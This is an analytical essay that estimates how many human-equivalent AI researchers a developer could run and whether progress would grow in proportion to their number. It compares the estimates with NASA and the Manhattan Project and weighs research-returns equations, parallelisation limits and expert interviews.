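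The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), by Denain, Ho and Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI. They estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways, from its hardware and from its usage. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. Its GPT-5 model probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the hardware could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter added for other software that used OpenAI's models, this came to 20 trillion tokens. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion, which is plausible because Google had reported 980 trillion tokens a month for its own models, or more than 30 trillion a day. Chan and colleagues'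 ten trillion is a rounder and slightly more cautious version of this estimate.

Both figures cover all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. The company would have to switch off ChatGPT to run 20 million AI researchers at once.

The number of tokens per researcher-day is harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues take their figure from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This measures how much the models wrote, but a model can write for eight hours without doing a day's worth of research. Chan and colleagues set aside how well current agents perform by assuming an expert-level system.

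Epoch AI tried two other conversions. One uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The other uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blogger's estimate, allots each AI worker 57.6 million output tokens for a 160-hour month. That is 100 tokens a second, or 2.9 million a day, which is near the middle of the GPT-5 range.

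The table applies each conversion to the same ten trillion tokens a day.

| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per day's work | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 42 million |
| Model output on RE-Bench | 500,000 | 20 million |
| An agent writing 100 tokens a second | 2.9 million | 3.5 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 1.3 to 12.5 million |

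The estimated size of the AI workforce varies more than thirtyfold depending on the conversion used. Conversions based on the tokens models use to finish a task, or on an agent that writes continuously, give smaller workforces than the one based on human thought. This is probably because agents spend many tokens reading files, checking their work and recovering from mistakes.

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. An older approach, which divides a developer's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers. 01.me estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, partly because it allots each worker so many tokens and assumes that providers keep half their capacity spare for busy periods.

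Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. If the first such system needed ten times as much computing per token, the 20 million would shrink to 2 million. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a tenfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about eleven months. The cost of research tasks may not follow the same trend, however, and a developer might spend the savings on a more capable model instead of more copies.

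### Updating the estimate

The figure of ten trillion tokens a day is based on an autumn 2025 estimate, and hardware has improved since then. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown much faster than its AI computing power, which rose 2.6-fold over the same period. If OpenAI's capacity kept pace with the world's, it could now generate about 46 trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that would be equivalent to 92 million researchers.

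But agents that work for hours without supervision may need more tokens than the models on which the 500,000 figure is based. If each researcher needs 2.9 million tokens a day, 46 trillion tokens would support 16 million researchers, which is close to the original estimate. Twenty million therefore remains a reasonable central figure, though a rough one.

There may be no single correct number of tokens per researcher-day. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tracked agents' success as it gave them larger token budgets, and it describes a model's capability as a curve that depends on the budget. It also distinguishes between spending the budget on one long run, which gives an agent room for extended work, and splitting it across parallel attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. A developer that runs ten instances on the same problem and keeps the best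 answer pays for ten instances to get one researcher's result.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how large the AI workforce could become, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Slow data-centre construction could delay this.

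These numbers are for the whole world, but the test claim is about individual developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A developer with a tenth of the new capacity could run roughly 3 to 17 million agents. These agents would have to share the hardware with paying customers, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage if recent trends in demand continue, particularly for the long tasks that agents do.

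Li and Bye count agents running at once, while Chan and colleagues count human-equivalent researchers, so we can't conclude that the two estimates roughly agree just because 3 to 17 million is close to 20 million.

### Copies, speed and human-equivalents

Suppose a developer generates ten trillion tokens a day and runs each instance at 100 tokens a second, day and night. An instance then produces 8.64 million tokens a day, so the developer can run about 1.2 million of them. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, each does the work of 17 people, which makes 20 million human-equivalents. If the developer slows every instance to 10 tokens a second, it can run 11.6 million, each doing the work of 1.7 people. The number of instances has risen tenfold and the amount of labour hasn't changed. (In practice hardware is often less efficient when it runs each copy very fast, so the trade is not exactly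 one for one.)

A count of instances can therefore mislead in both directions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which, by October 2027, the leading AI developer runs about 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. There are somewhat fewer copies than NASA had workers at its peak in 1965, but after adjusting for speed, they do as much thinking as 19 million people, or 46 times NASA's peak workforce. They would still not satisfy the wording of the test claim, which refers to millions of instances, even though a million slow copies might do far less thinking.

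The scenario's dates are less certain than they look. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The counts are also forecasts, because they come from a model of future hardware.

The 19 million is also less comparable with Chan and colleagues' 20 million than it seems. They divide a full day of AI tokens by an eight-hour human workday, so their figure already includes the extra hours AI can work. The 19 million is only the number of copies multiplied by their speed, which leaves those hours out. Including them would raise the scenario's workforce to about 56 million.

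"Human speed" has no agreed value. The *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, and equates that speed with 500 words a second. This implies that humans think at 10 words a second. Epoch AI's figure is 380 words a minute, or about 6.3 a second, which would put the same copies at 79 times human speed.

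In the supplement, these copies use 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on chips designed for running models. On OpenAI's hardware of late 2025, 6% of all computing power would have been about a seventh of what the company used to run models. If OpenAI had reserved only that much for research, Chan and colleagues' method would give just under 3 million researchers instead of 20 million. The lower figure is more realistic because the company also needs computing power to serve customers.

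Multiplying copies by speed also treats many slow workers as equal to a few fast ones. A copy that thinks 57 times as fast as a person could do a year of reasoning in under a week, but 57 copies at human speed could not if each step depended on the one before. The calculation ignores differences in quality too. Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. The scenario's copies are better than any human researcher, so 19 million may understate their research labour. For weaker systems, the same calculation would give too high a figure.

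In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast 100 million automated researchers, which is five times Chan and colleagues' central figure but within their range. His forecast assumed a larger, future stock of chips, whereas their estimate used existing capacity. *Counting AGIs*, a collection and analysis of such estimates on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as counting human-equivalents and expecting more than ten times human speed soon afterwards. It isn't clear whether the 100 million already includes that speed-up. If it doesn't, a tenfold speed-up would raise the total to a billion.

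The same collection quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected that the chips used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it at 10 words a second, with ten times as many for GPT-6. That is about the speed AI 2027 assigns to human thought, so in his case the number of copies roughly equals the amount of human-speed thinking.

### How many times larger?

The table shows each AI figure divided by the two programmes' peak workforces and by rough estimates of their research staff. NASA's numbers include its work outside Apollo.

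| AI workforce | Manhattan Project, everyone (125,000) | NASA, everyone (411,000) | Manhattan Project, research (about 10,000) | NASA, scientists and engineers (about 80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, copies (330,000) | 2.6 | 0.8 | 33 | 4 |
| The same, copies × speed (19 million) | 150 | 46 | 1,900 | 240 |
| Epoch AI, human-equivalents on current tasks (7 million) | 56 | 17 | 700 | 88 |
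| Chan and colleagues, human-equivalents, low (2 million) | 16 | 5 | 200 | 25 |
| The same, central (20 million) | 160 | 49 | 2,000 | 250 |
| The same, high (200 million) | 1,600 | 490 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Aschenbrenner, human-equivalents (100 million) | 800 | 240 | 10,000 | 1,300 |

The most familiar comparison is between an AI workforce and everyone at NASA or on the Manhattan Project, which makes the increase in research labour look too small. Chan and colleagues' central estimate of the AI workforce is 49 times the size of NASA's whole workforce, but 250 times the number of its scientists and engineers.

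The test claim is worded in terms of AI instances, but its argument depends on the number of human-equivalent researchers. The conclusion is that progress will rise in proportion to labour, yet a developer can run ten times as many instances, as in the example above, without adding any labour. For human workers, the matching unit is the number of research and engineering staff at one time, adjusted for hours where the records allow.

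The claim also needs a baseline, because "proportionate" refers to an increase, and the natural baseline is the developer's current research staff. If that is 5,000 people, 20 million human-equivalents would be a 4,000-fold increase. Whether research would speed up by anything close to that factor depends on how much each additional researcher contributes, which a headcount doesn't measure.

Someone also has to decide what share of the labour goes to safety research. Even 1% of 20 million human-equivalents would be 200,000, twenty times the Manhattan Project's research staff. But the conversion from tokens to researchers relies on scored tasks, such as those in RE-Bench, so it carries over reasonably well only to safety work that uses benchmarks. Conceptual alignment research lacks such scores, so a developer could report how many instances it had assigned to that work but not how many human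 researchers they were equivalent to.

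## Extrapolating beyond the largest past workforces

Twenty million human-equivalent researchers would be about 250 times as many as NASA's scientists and engineers in 1965, and thousands of times the research staff of a leading AI developer today. Forecasting what they would achieve requires extending a relationship between labour and progress observed in much smaller workforces. The test claim assumes this relationship is a straight line, so a thousand times the labour brings a thousand times the pace of progress. Economists usually prefer a curve, but they also have to extend it far beyond their data.

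### Why a good fit can fail further out

Suppose bacteria double every hour in a flask that has room for a billion of them. If a biologist counts them accurately as they grow from 1,000 to 1 million, an exponential curve will fit the counts almost perfectly. Even at 1 million, crowding slows growth by only 0.1%, which is too little to show up in the counts. Ten hours later, the curve predicts just over a billion bacteria, but the flask holds about half that. After another five hours, the curve predicts 33 billion and the flask holds just under 1 billion.

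Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same point about models of AI progress, that a term which is negligible at first can come to dominate. He doesn't think this makes the models useless, since a model can be very good over a limited range, but forecasters have to work out where that range ends.

A forecast about AI research labour goes beyond past experience in three ways, the most obvious being total size. National research workforces run into the millions, but their members work on thousands of separate problems, so we can't infer from them how many people can usefully work on one problem.

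Automated research labour could also grow unusually fast. NASA's total workforce grew by about 55% a year between 1960 and 1965, and OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Chan and colleagues forecast hundredfold growth in months or years, based partly on the falling price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance. That price has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in labour would take between eight months and about two years.

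Chan and colleagues contrast this with the seven decades they say it took for the number of US researchers to grow a hundredfold, but the source they cite gives a much smaller increase. Bloom and colleagues report a 23-fold rise between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take more than a century. Their measure is spending on research, software and creative works divided by the earnings of highly educated men, not a headcount. The slower growth strengthens Chan and colleagues' contrast, but it also makes the historical record even less like the case they want to forecast.

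The speed of growth matters as well as its size, because organisations adapt as they grow. A laboratory that grows a hundredfold over thirty years can develop new instruments, specialisms and ways of dividing the work, while one that grows as much in a year has to rely mostly on those it already has.

The third difference from past surges is that the workers would be copies of a model rather than people. Each new copy needs no training, but because the copies share the same flaws, the thousandth may add less than the thousandth person would. Estimates based on human researchers do not show which effect is larger.

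### The standard equation

Most economic models of automated AI research adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

- **A** is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third as much computing power as last year's to train an equally good model, A has tripled.
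- **dA/dt** is how much A rises per unit of time.
- **E** is research labour, measured in human-equivalent researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) is the labour exponent. Doubling E multiplies the pace of progress at that moment by 2^λ.
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If labour stays the same, each doubling of A divides the pace by 2^β.

The pace of progress here is the growth rate of A, which we get by dividing both sides by A:

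(dA/dt) ÷ A = A^(−β) E^λ

With λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace, as the test claim assumes. With λ = 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by only 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times the labour. Economists usually expect λ to be at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate the rest.

Full automation turns the equation into a feedback loop. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software then lets the developer run proportionally more researchers on that hardware, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this for E gives:

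(dA/dt) ÷ A = k^λ A^(λ−β)

The pace now depends only on A. It rises as the software improves if λ − β is positive, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

The step E = kA holds exactly if A measures how cheaply a developer can run a model, since halving the cost doubles the number of copies. It is less certain if A measures how cheaply a developer can train one. Better training methods produce more capable models instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues accept that converting capability into a proportional number of researchers may be wrong.

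Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as much work as the last but only doubles the labour. This ratio corresponds to an r of about 0.63.

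If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. Nobody expects infinite progress in eight months, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

The test claim depends mainly on λ, whereas most studies of automated AI research have tried to estimate r. An r above 1 would not make the claim true. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25 and progress would keep accelerating, but a hundredfold increase in labour would at first make progress only ten times faster. With λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5. The same increase would then speed up research a hundredfold, as the test claim predicts, but the gain would fade as the remaining problems became harder.

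### What the estimates are based on

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three areas of AI. It used the number of papers published in each area as a proxy for research effort, and compared growth in that number with estimates of how fast software had improved. It also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has since used the falling cost of running models to estimate the returns to research. That cost is closer to what determines how many AI researchers a developer can run.

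| Estimate | Central r | Range | Central r if computing power for experiments stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | Not given | 0.32 |
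| Tadepalli, cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Not estimated |

The ranges are 90% intervals for Ho and Whitfill and a 95% interval for Tadepalli. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and it relies on a count of papers on language, which is a weak measure of effort because it leaves out relevant work in other areas. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision research. The measure of results is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each area and had to assume it was constant.

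The OpenAI estimate avoids counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its share of OpenAI's research budget, so the combined input doubled about 1.66 times a year. Software efficiency doubled about 1.59 times a year, and dividing this by the rate for inputs gives an r of 0.96. The estimate leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. If academic effort has grown more slowly, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, including it would raise r.

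Growing computing power makes all these estimates hard to interpret, because some software improvements help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones otherwise. An analyst who credits such gains to researchers alone will overestimate what researchers could achieve with fixed hardware. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which biases them downward.

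If labour and computing power can partly replace each other, in the proportions Ho and Whitfill assume for OpenAI, increasing labour alone has only a third of the effect of increasing both. Every central estimate then falls below 1, as the last column of the table shows, although the top of the range for language models is still about 1.07. If research strictly requires more computing power, the feedback loop fails whatever the value of r.

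### Why the data say little about λ

Even a good estimate of r would leave λ uncertain. In the equation, labour and software quality can both grow at steady rates only if the benefit of extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the problems. The ratio of the two growth rates therefore gives r, but many pairs of λ and β fit the record equally well.

Averaged over the three areas, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.36 gives the same r. Both pairs would fit a history of steady growth. But for a sudden hundredfold increase in labour, the first pair predicts a pace about 630 times as fast, and the second predicts one 10 times as fast.

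*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how severe this problem is in the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the US economy. The series has 67 annual figures, from 1948 to 2014, but research effort and productivity rose so closely together that the figures contain only about as much information on λ as three independent ones. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

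A surge would be much more informative than steady growth if someone measured the pace of research before and after it, because labour would jump while the problems stayed roughly as hard.

### A ceiling on useful labour

The standard equation puts no upper limit on how much extra labour can speed up research. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times more labour always makes research ten times faster, whether the developer starts with a hundred researchers or a hundred million. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. A second team that does the same research as the first adds almost nothing, because a second copy of an idea is worthless. Extra researchers therefore help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

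His example is a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. The tools available at a given time thus set a parallelisation ceiling, and in the simplest version of the theory:

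useful labour = the smaller of labour supplied and the parallelisation ceiling

Trammell sees two main reasons for a ceiling in AI research. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so extra hardware lets a developer run more experiments in parallel but doesn't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions to pursue. A developer couldn't avoid these problems by trying every possibility at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every version would require a structure far too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

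He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling greatly, but only once. New instances can start with the same knowledge and context as the others, without years of education or months of settling in, and instances can immediately use each other's code, experiment logs and results. After that jump, the ceiling would rise only as fast as researchers found better ways to divide and coordinate the work, such as the software Anthropic uses to organise teams of AI agents.

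What happens to the feedback loop then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases, all of which assume that r is high enough for progress to accelerate under the standard equation:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research labour, it makes no difference and progress accelerates as the equation predicts.
- If the ceiling rises faster than the technology as a whole but more slowly than labour, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
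- If the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep increasing.

If r is below 1, progress does not accelerate indefinitely in his model either. He doesn't claim to know which case applies to AI, and says hardly anyone has studied the question. Past data may not help much, because he thinks tools for dividing research have usually improved fast enough to keep researchers the scarcer input.

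### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 4,000 researchers, λ is 0.5 and the parallelisation ceiling is one million. These numbers are illustrative. The example concerns the immediate effect of a surge, so it leaves out β. The table shows how many times faster research becomes.

| Research labour | Increase in labour | Pace, standard equation | Pace, with a ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
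| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 400,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 250 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 million | 5,000 | 71 | 16 |

The two models give the same forecasts for workforces of up to one million researchers, so even perfect records of workforces in that range, including NASA's, would give no evidence about which model is right. At 20 million researchers, one forecast is more than four times the other.

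A real ceiling would probably take effect gradually. In one simple formula, effective labour equals the labour supplied times the ceiling, divided by the sum of the two. With 4,000 researchers and a ceiling of one million, the developer loses only 0.4% of their labour. A tenfold expansion then makes research 3.11 times faster, compared with 3.16 times without a ceiling, a gap too small to detect in real data. At 400,000 researchers, the pace is 8.5 times the original instead of 10 times, a gap that careful measurement might reveal. A developer would therefore get some warning of a gradual ceiling, but only if it measured its progress as it expanded.

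The test claim predicts proportionate progress, so a 5,000-fold increase in labour would make research 5,000 times faster. Neither model supports that in this example. The claim would be exactly right if λ = 1 and there were no ceiling. With λ = 1 and a ceiling of one million, research would become 250 times faster, a twentieth of what the claim predicts.

### Carrying an exponent too far

The averaged estimate of λ = 1.40 implies a much larger speedup from the same 5,000-fold increase. Research would become about 150,000 times faster, and a year of progress at the old pace would take three and a half minutes. This can't be right, because a single training run can last three months or more.

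Nobody has proposed using the estimate this way. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and attribute it to the data. Like Chan and colleagues, they also warn that economists developed such models for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and that the models may not apply to enormous increases in research labour. But a reader who saw the figure of 1.40 without these warnings could easily make the calculation.

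The exponent of 1.40 describes the response to all research inputs together. If hardware is fixed and labour accounts for a third of the inputs' combined effect, the exponent on labour alone is about 0.47, and a 5,000-fold increase in labour makes research about 53 times faster. If computing power grows along with labour, the same published estimate implies that research becomes about 150,000 times faster.

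Chan and colleagues use the estimate more cautiously. They start from today's pace, at which software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and calculate how quickly the feedback loop would increase that pace. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. But this calculation also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the data hardly constrain. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, r is the same, but each doubling takes 91% as long as the last and reaching ten times today's pace takes about 44 months.

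The extrapolation also depends on the choice of equation. In the standard form, any feedback that makes growth faster than exponential leads to infinite progress at a definite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a fixed power of A. If dA/dt instead equals A times its logarithm, growth is still faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date. Data from a limited period might not distinguish the two equations.

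Anyone citing a published exponent should therefore state the conditions under which it was estimated. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.96, for example, describes a company whose human staff grew about 2.3-fold a year while its spending on computing power grew even faster. Applying that figure to millions of AI instances on fixed hardware requires a separate argument for why it should still hold.

### The case for acceleration

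Eth and Davidson think there is such an argument, but acknowledge the uncertainty. They estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that a fully automated workforce might cut this to a month or two even before the feedback loop had any effect. They also collect estimates of r for several kinds of software, with central figures of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these are above 1, but the estimate Forethought considers most relevant, the one for image recognition, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

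They also show that an r below 1, which would rule out endless acceleration, could still allow fast progress. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling in software quality after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. They roughly estimate that leading AI systems now improve by a similar amount each year, but partly because of more and better hardware.

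They argue that better algorithms would ease the shortage of computing power, because experiments and training runs would need less of it and a developer could run more of them on the same hardware. This helps if researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. It helps much less if each new generation of models has to be larger and researchers can test ideas only near full size, because the experiments then grow with the models.

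Another argument for acceleration is that AI researchers may become better as well as more numerous. The standard equation treats quality and number as interchangeable, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. Tadepalli therefore uses a model that separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work a developer's hardware can do on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If AI only becomes more efficient with hardware, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only learns to do more tasks, the developer has to divide the same hardware among more of them.

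Tadepalli measures the first kind of improvement by the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates around 60% of the remaining research work. The resulting returns figure, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate, is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency figure in the earlier table, 1.07, is much closer to the threshold. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both figures were above 1 in 49% of cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as a probability. The model also does not account for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

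The parallelisation ceiling is not fixed either, because raising it is a research problem that AI could work on. If better coordination raised the ceiling in the worked example from one million to 20 million, research would become 71 times faster instead of 16 times. Trammell adds that AI instances could improve their research judgement much faster than people do, and that developers might eventually make the instances' thinking more varied than a human team's, although today it is much less varied. Forecasters who rely on past experience with large human teams could therefore be too pessimistic about AI.

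Ord's main objection is that each turn of the feedback loop takes a minimum time, which he calls the generation time. If a developer needs at least three months to train each new model, the loop can turn at most four times a year. Progress then can't become infinite by any fixed date, however large each improvement is. But the improvements could still get bigger with each model, and Ord accepts that an accelerating curve might fit for only a short time and yet cover an enormous range of capabilities. A minimum generation time rules out the most extreme forecasts, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow.

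These estimates all concern capabilities research, because the equation requires a measurable A. For safety work with benchmarks, A could be the rate at which a model avoids a known failure, converted to a suitable scale, but nobody has a long record of both that rate and the labour behind it. Conceptual alignment research has no agreed measure of A. It may also have a lower parallelisation ceiling, because it depends more on human review.

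In the worked example, if capability research could use at most one million researchers at once and conceptual alignment research only 100,000, and each started with 4,000, a surge to 20 million in each field would make capability research 16 times faster and alignment research 5 times faster. Alignment would fall further behind, and moving more AI labour into it would not help until someone found a way for it to use more researchers at once.

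## Checking the comparison against evidence from AI research

Evidence about how AI research responds to extra labour would be better than a guess at λ, but looking for it raises a problem for the comparison. We can trust a past case as a guide to a new one only if we know that the two work alike in the ways that matter, and if we know that much about the new case, we might as well forecast from it directly. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem, the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). For the test claim, we need to know how AI developers respond to extra labour before we can rely on Apollo, and knowing that may make the comparison with Apollo unnecessary.

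Steel's answer is to trace how the cause produces its effect in the past case, and then to compare only the steps where the two cases are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever does in mice. Toxicologists wanted to know which animal was the better guide to people, but they couldn't experiment on people. They knew that the liver turns the poison into a reactive compound, which damages DNA unless an enzyme neutralises it first. The species differ mainly in how well they neutralise the compound. Mice do this very efficiently, while rats and humans don't, so the rat is the better guide. Toxicologists could work this out without knowing how often aflatoxin gives people cancer.

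Steel adds that researchers can often skip the early steps, because any early difference that affects the outcome will show up at a later step that every path passes through. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) describes Steel's method as similar in spirit to older accounts of analogy but more detailed, and suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott applies Steel's ideas to research on language models, where he thinks many problems stem from the limits of extrapolation.

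In a research surge, extra workers produce more ideas and code, which lead to more or better experiments. Someone then judges the results, and the good ones go into the product. Copying a model clearly multiplies the supply of ideas and code, so comparing the cases on that point would tell us little. AI labour is more likely to differ from NASA's in whether extra workers do different things, how much they can learn without extra hardware, and whether anyone can judge what they produce. Extra labour improves the product only through usable results, so the most informative evidence would show how much faster these arrive as labour grows.

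### Running the scale backwards

Nobody can yet observe a developer with thousands of times its present labour, but we can imagine one with much less. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, which suggests that extra labour could speed up progress substantially.

A more detailed thought experiment compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing power:

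| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading developer | Typical after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at a developer with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person. A year feels like 50 years to them, and their chips seem 50 times slower.

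The people who proposed this comparison guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They see no reason why today's staffing should be exactly where extra labour stops helping, so they expect AutomatedCorp to beat NormalCorp by at least a similar factor. Their best guess is about 20 times. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. A company staffed at our speed would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could make the same argument about it.

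AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, each with 50 times as long to think, so it has 2,500 times the labour. A 20-fold speed-up would imply a λ of about 0.38, or lower if we also account for the better quality of its staff. People who expect automation to transform AI research put the gain at less than a hundredth of what the test claim predicts.

One reader objected that SlowCorp, with 625,000 chips for each researcher, would struggle mainly because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always worked this way would have learned to automate far more of its experiments. If so, the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp exaggerates the value of labour. The same mismatch would also count against a sudden surge in labour, because a developer that acquired 2,500 times its usual labour would start with methods designed for a different ratio.

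Another reader objected that SlowCorp would fail because a week is too short for a large training run, however many chips it has. This reader thought it would be fairer to give the staff 200,000 chips for 50 years but only one four-hour working session a year, and that they would then get much more done. The inventors replied that the problem can be ignored by imagining chips that run 50 times faster. That makes the comparison cleaner, but real developers can't ignore the time a training run takes.

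The most serious objection is that progress may depend on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which extra labour doesn't increase. One participant doubted that anybody could have developed today's reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A possible reply is that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near their full size. It might train them with a thousandth of the computing power, a loss that AutomatedCorp's inventors equate to a little over four years of progress on algorithms.

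Another reader expected duplication to keep the gain closer to 10 times than 20 times, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The thought experiment is a good reply to anyone who thinks labour hardly matters, since few people believe SlowCorp would keep up, but estimates of the gain still rest on intuition.

### Asking AI researchers

People who do the work may have better intuitions. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and additional computing power would run the copies. This is a 900-fold increase in labour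 with no extra hardware for research, close to the situation in the test claim.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for three years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | About 3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
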